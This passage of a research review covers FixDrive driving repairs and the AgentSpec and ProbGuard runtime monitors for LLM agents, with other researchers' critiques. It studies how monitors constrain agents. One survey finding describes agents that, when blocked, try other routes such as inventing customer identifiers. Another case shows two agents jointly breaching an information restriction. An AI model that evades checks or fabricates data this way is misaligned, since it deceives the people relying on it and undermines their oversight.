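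ACAV found causes in 103 of 110 simulated accidents, and the other seven were minor scrapes. Loss of control was among the causes in all 103 because every accident happened in rain or snow, so it does little to distinguish one accident from another. A stronger test used 1,206 accidents from versions of Apollo in which the team had planted one of eight faults, so it knew the correct cause. ACAV identified the cause in 96% of the accidents with a prediction fault and 86% of those with a planning fault. Planning faults were harder because several causes often occurred together. For example, a car that overtakes everything is also more likely to skid.

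Huijia Sun and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults differ from real ones. They got ACAV running with a second driving system, Autoware, but measured its performance only on Apollo because they had no suitable fuzzer for Autoware. ACAV may give poor results when another vehicle hits the car from behind. Even when ACAV is correct, it identifies the kind of mistake but not the lines of code that an engineer needs to change.

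Yang Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *FixDrive*, addressed repair without changing Apollo's code. REDriver corrects one path at a time, and its changes to coordinates tell a person very little. FixDrive produces general rules in a small language called µDrive, which people can read. One such rule amounts to:

```
when   the car enters a junction
if     an obstacle is within 20 m and the light is green
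then   plan for a speed of 30 km/h
until  the car leaves the junction
```

Poskitt and his colleagues later reused the traffic laws and repair rules in monitors for LLM agents.

To write a rule, FixDrive starts from a recording of a drive that broke the law. It finds the moment of the violation and an earlier "near miss", when the car first came within a chosen margin of breaking the law. With a speed limit of 60 km/h and a margin of 5, the near miss is the moment the car reaches 55. FixDrive sends pictures of both moments to GPT-4 Turbo, a multimodal model, along with a description of the weather, a statement of the law and an instruction to imagine that it is a driver. A fixed format ensures that the answer is a valid µDrive program. FixDrive does all this after the drive, because such models are too slow and unpredictable to control a moving car.

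The team tried FixDrive on eight scenarios in which Apollo complied in at most 20% of runs. REDriver never succeeded in four of them. The model produced 20 suggestions for each scenario, and 15% to 100% of them worked, depending on the scenario. The successful ones then worked in every run. When the team replaced the pictures with written descriptions, the success rate fell to 20% or less in seven of the eight scenarios.

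The $0.08 in the paper's full title is the price of one suggestion at the rates of the time. With a success rate of 15%, a working repair would cost about 50 cents on average, and a full set of 20 suggestions costs about $1.60. The analysis usually took around ten minutes.

To check whether rules written for eight incidents made the car drive worse in other situations, the team applied all 22 resulting programs to Apollo's 269 official scenarios. The car completed 253 of them, up from 244, and had eight accidents instead of nine. In the remaining accidents, other road users hit it from behind. The car also drove faster on average, and its estimated energy use rose by a third on one of the three maps.

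How well FixDrive would handle new incidents is less certain. The team tried seven near-miss thresholds. Only a value of 15 led to a repair in all eight scenarios, and they chose it using those same scenarios. Yang Sun and colleagues also note that Apollo's own caution can prevent a sensible rule from having any effect, and that they can't guarantee any particular suggestion will work. They rely on the simulator to separate good suggestions from bad ones, so a rule that depends on an unrealistic feature of the simulated traffic could still pass.

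## Safety rules and risk prediction for LLM agents, 2025 and 2026

FixDrive used a language model to write rules for a car. Poskitt and Jun Sun also worked on rules for LLM agents, with Haoyu Wang, a doctoral student at SMU, as lead author.

An LLM agent works in a loop in which the model picks an action, such as running code or sending an email, receives the result and picks the next action. The same request can lead to different actions each time, so it is very hard to prove in advance what the agent will do. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) instead uses runtime enforcement, as REDriver had for cars. It provides a small language for writing rules and a monitor that applies them while the agent runs. The paper appeared online in March 2025 and at the ICSE conference in April 2026.

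### A rule for paying Bob

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent with access to financial tools, "Can you help me transfer $100 to Bob?" Bob is the user's son and often receives money, so the payment should go through without fuss. But the user may also have a friend or a new colleague called Bob. This rule guards against a mix-up:

```
rule     @inspect_transfer
trigger  Transfer
check    !is_to_family_member
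enforce  user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a transfer the agent is about to make. A rule can also start when the agent's surroundings change or when it finishes a task. The check lists conditions that must all be true, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient is not a family member, the enforcement line makes the agent pause and ask the user whether to go ahead. A rule can instead end the task, carry out a fixed action, or tell the model that it is about to break a rule and ask it to plan again.

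Somebody has to write the short piece of Python code that `is_to_family_member` stands for, and if that code compared only first names, it would approve a payment to the wrong Bob. But once the code is correct, the rule applies every time, whereas a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. The checks took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run of the code-writing agent took 25 seconds.

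### Trials on code, housework and driving

For the first trial, Wang and colleagues used a benchmark with 30 dangerous requests in each of 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. They wrote 25 rules by hand from descriptions of these risks. One rule prompts the user to inspect any program that fetches a page from a website not on an approved list and prints the contents.

The paper reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. The agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% if the 58 unflagged programs that did not contain the requested bug are excluded. Most of the remaining misses involved side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through the time a program takes. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in that category. They also flagged 58 programs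 that the researchers then judged harmless and allowed to run.

In the second trial, the agent controlled a robotic arm in simulated household tasks. Without rules, it carried out between 15% and 79% of the dangerous instructions in nine of the ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth. With rules, it carried out none in any category. One rule lets the agent pour liquid only onto items on an approved list, so it can pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. That rule prevented 96 dangerous scenarios. With the rules, the agent completed 54.26% of harmless tasks, down from 58.62%, a drop that Wang and colleagues call "perhaps acceptable" for the gain in safety.

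The driving trial used the eight FixDrive scenarios in which Apollo had broken a law, crashed or got stuck. With AgentSpec enforcing the rules, the car complied in every run of every scenario. This result is weaker evidence about LLM agents than the other two, because Apollo does not use a large language model to drive and the rules came from FixDrive, which had already found repairs for these scenarios.

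### When a model writes the rules

Writing rules by hand takes time and knowledge of the field, so the team also asked OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, to write them. For the code and household agents, the prompt included a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and the team tested the rules on the rest.

The model's rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some covered only the files named in the examples, so the agent could still delete other files that were just as important. In the household tasks, 95.56% of the actions that the rules flagged were dangerous (precision), but the rules flagged only 70.96% of the dangerous actions (recall). One rule did not flag heating a kettle full of wine, which is unsafe. Another banned all pouring, including watering houseplants.

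The model's rules prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Two failures came from a rule that didn't correctly specify what to do at traffic lights, and the third from a speed limit that covered only the fast lane. The model's rule for avoiding collisions worked but was crude. It makes the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle is within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusts the car's distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Wang and colleagues suggest making the safety requirements more precise and adding good driving practice to the prompt.

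### Predicting danger before a rule is broken

*ProbGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) argues that rules like AgentSpec's often take effect too late. For example, a rule against collisions is little help once a car can no longer stop in time. Poskitt and Sun wrote the paper with Wang and with Jiali Wei of Xi'an Jiaotong University. It first appeared in August 2025 as Pro2Guard, and the ASE conference included it in its October 2026 programme.

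Their main example is a household robot that has turned on the stove to cook dinner when the user asks it to fetch a parcel from the porch. The safety rule forbids the robot from being out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The best moment to intervene is when the robot walks out, before it has broken the rule.

ProbGuard first reduces each situation to a few true-or-false conditions. Here it needs only three, which are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of values is a state, and the unsafe state is the one where the stove is on, the robot is out of the kitchen, and the time limit has passed.

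ProbGuard then learns from recorded runs how often one state follows another. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. For household tasks, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible step, so that a step missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.

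From the chain, a standard tool calculates the risk in each state, meaning the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state from there:

risk(s) = the sum, over every possible next state t, of P(s → t) × risk(t)

The risk in the unsafe state is 1. Subtracting the risk from 1 gives the chance of staying safe, and ProbGuard steps in when that chance falls below a threshold chosen by the user. If the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, its chance of staying safe is 0.86. If the threshold is 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning to the model's prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the predicted risk. The model still chooses the next action, and it may now turn off the stove before leaving. In a stricter mode, ProbGuard halts the task.

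Wang and Wei and their co-authors tested both modes on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt the task | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt the task | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt the task | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt the task | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

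Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completion rate. Halting at the same threshold reduced it by 93.60%, but the agent then finished only about one task in ten. The most lenient halting setting completed about as many tasks as warnings did, but with twice the rate of unsafe behaviour.

The paper does not show that ProbGuard is safer than AgentSpec. It reports that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but gives no safety or completion rates for AgentSpec on the same tasks. Although the team presents ProbGuard as a way to avoid hand-written rules, an expert still has to define the unsafe states and choose the facts, which took about 200 lines of code for the household agent and 250 for the car.

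### Warning times on the road

For driving, the team reused traffic laws from LawBreaker. Many of these laws require an action by a deadline, such as moving off within ten seconds when the light is green and the way is clear. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the Markov chain and treats an expired countdown as the unsafe state, so it can use the same calculation.

The team measured how many seconds before a violation ProbGuard and REDriver each gave their first warning. ProbGuard's threshold is a probability, while REDriver's is the margin left before a violation. Raising the threshold makes either system more cautious.

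| Scenario | ProbGuard, 0.3 | ProbGuard, 0.7 | REDriver, 0.4 | REDriver, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 15.84 |
| 2. Stop for a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 3. Avoid a collision | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 4. Stop for a red light | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 3.53 |
| 5. Stop for a red light | 6.22 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 8.04 |
| 6. Avoid a collision | 12.57 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
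| 7. Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

ProbGuard gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, at a threshold of 0.7. At that threshold it also raised an alarm in every safe drive the team tested, so the warning would mean little to a driver. The false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and zero at 0.3. The results at 0.3 are therefore the useful ones, but in three of the seven scenarios at that threshold, the warning came less than a second before the violation.

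Scenario 3, a difficult left turn, shows why the threshold matters. When the car is moving slowly and no road user with priority is ahead, its chance of avoiding a collision in the model is about 53%. When a vehicle with priority is ahead, the chance falls to 43%. A threshold of 0.7 raises an alarm in both situations, 0.5 only in the second and 0.3 in neither.

With ProbGuard set to 0.3, it warned earlier than REDriver's least cautious setting in six of the seven scenarios. Compared with REDriver's most cautious setting, it warned earlier in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. The paper reports false-alarm rates only for ProbGuard, so the results do not show which system better balances early warnings against false alarms. ProbGuard's scale is easier to interpret because REDriver's margin can measure distance in one rule and speed in another.

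### Why 30 runs fall short

The team learned each driving model from only 30 runs, which can easily miss rare events. An event that happens in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of not appearing in any of the 30.

ProbGuard's formal guarantee requires the calculated chance of staying safe to be within 0.1 of the true figure, with 95% confidence. For the driving scenarios, that takes between 185 and 1,016 runs. Even these numbers apply to a weaker form of the guarantee, in which ProbGuard treats any step absent from the recorded runs as impossible.

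The stronger form could not be achieved because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, and some state changes have a probability below 1 in 100,000. Tiny errors in these low probabilities add up over a long drive. The number of runs needed grows with the square of a factor that measures this build-up, and for driving that factor was between 10 million and 100 million.

Wang and Wei's team acknowledges the shortfall and says the experiments tested whether the warnings were useful with a realistic amount of data. Even with enough runs, the guarantee allows an error of 0.1, and in the stove example 0.86 is only 0.04 below the threshold. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant. If the risk depends on an earlier event that the facts leave out, the prediction may be wrong however many runs the team records.

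### Appraisals by other researchers

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety. They also found that AgentSpec, ProbGuard and a similar system offer guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. This describes AgentSpec better than ProbGuard, whose household calculation has no time limit, though its 30-run models lacked the formal guarantee. They gave the evidence for ProbGuard's driving warnings their lowest grade, "Very Low", partly because it comes from a single study. Seven of the survey's nine main claims about the field received the same grade.

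Dantas and colleagues also question whether blocking dangerous actions is enough. They cite a test in which another system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions on customer-service tasks, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that checks can also help an agent finish its work. They credit AgentSpec and another system with showing that software can check an agent's actions before they happen, but they tested four checks of their own. Their agent handled airline bookings with tools that would carry out a cancellation even when the airline's policy forbade it. Nothing signalled the mistake, and the task failed because the booking was wrong. With the checks, the success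 rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

Nearly all of the improvement came from one check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. A check on baggage was right in only 2 of 42 cases. In a retail test, where the tools already refused forbidden requests, extra checks brought no benefit. Reddy and colleagues conclude that checks improve results when the tools don't enforce the policy and software can decide the rule from the records. Even then, the agent has to find an acceptable alternative after a refusal, and in one task the same check blocked it repeatedly and it never succeeded.

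Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) raise a different objection in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They point out that AgentSpec applies to individual agents and does not connect its checks to the total risk an organisation faces. They imagine a bank whose advisory and trading agents must not share certain information. The advisory agent reads confidential details of a deal, then asks the trading agent for help. Each agent follows its own rules, but together they may breach that restriction. An AgentSpec check can take account of what one agent did earlier, but the AgentSpec paper does not cover a case like this. ProbGuard was also tested on one agent at a time. Kaptein and colleagues offer a framework for such cases but report no experiments.

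### Published views on software bots and research

Poskitt had considered groups of cooperating agents before AgentSpec appeared. In *Bot-Driven Development*, Treude and Poskitt (2024) look ahead to software projects in which bots take the initiative. Poskitt and his SMU colleague Christoph Treude presented the paper at a workshop in April 2025. They start from pair programming, in which a "driver" writes the code and a "navigator" thinks about the wider design. They argue that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot did neither job fully at the time, because it only responded to what the programmer was writing.

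In the future they describe, one bot might find a security weakness, a second might look for an updated library that fixes it, and a third might check whether the update slows the program down. The developer would become a moderator who sets goals and steps in when the bots go wrong. Treude and Poskitt expect faster feedback and less routine work, but the paper is a research agenda and does not test these ideas. Its open questions include what makes developers trust a bot, how often a bot should interrupt them, and how to keep it within a project's security rules. They also ask who is accountable when a bot's own decision causes a serious bug, and call for new governance structures and clear guidelines. According to his CV, Poskitt joined a project in 2025 led by Treude and Ezekiel Soremekun on using coordinated agents to update old software, with a S$125,000 grant.

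The ProbGuard paper argues that formally defined safety constraints should be a basic part of an agent's design, as type systems, contracts and runtime monitors are in ordinary software. This fits Poskitt's December 2025 account of his research, in which he describes adapting established software-quality methods to complex systems, recently including AI agents.

In *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026) argue that good writing has become a weaker sign of careful research, because AI tools can quickly polish prose and find missing citations. Checking whether the code works and the data support the claims still takes time and expertise. At the ICSE conference, researchers can submit artifacts, such as code and data, for a separate evaluation only after their paper has been accepted. Treude, Poskitt and Hoda want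 artifacts to count towards acceptance whenever a paper's claims depend on them.

Reviewers are already short of time, so Treude and colleagues propose that reviewers spend less of it criticising the writing. They accept that theoretical papers may have no artifacts to check, and that studies involving private data may be able to share only samples. They also recognise that AI can make a weak artifact look well documented, so they want reviewers to judge an artifact by whether it supports the paper's claims, rather than by its polish. They think AI systems cannot yet judge scientific validity reliably, but could eventually take over some technical checks, such as whether a paper's claims match its results.
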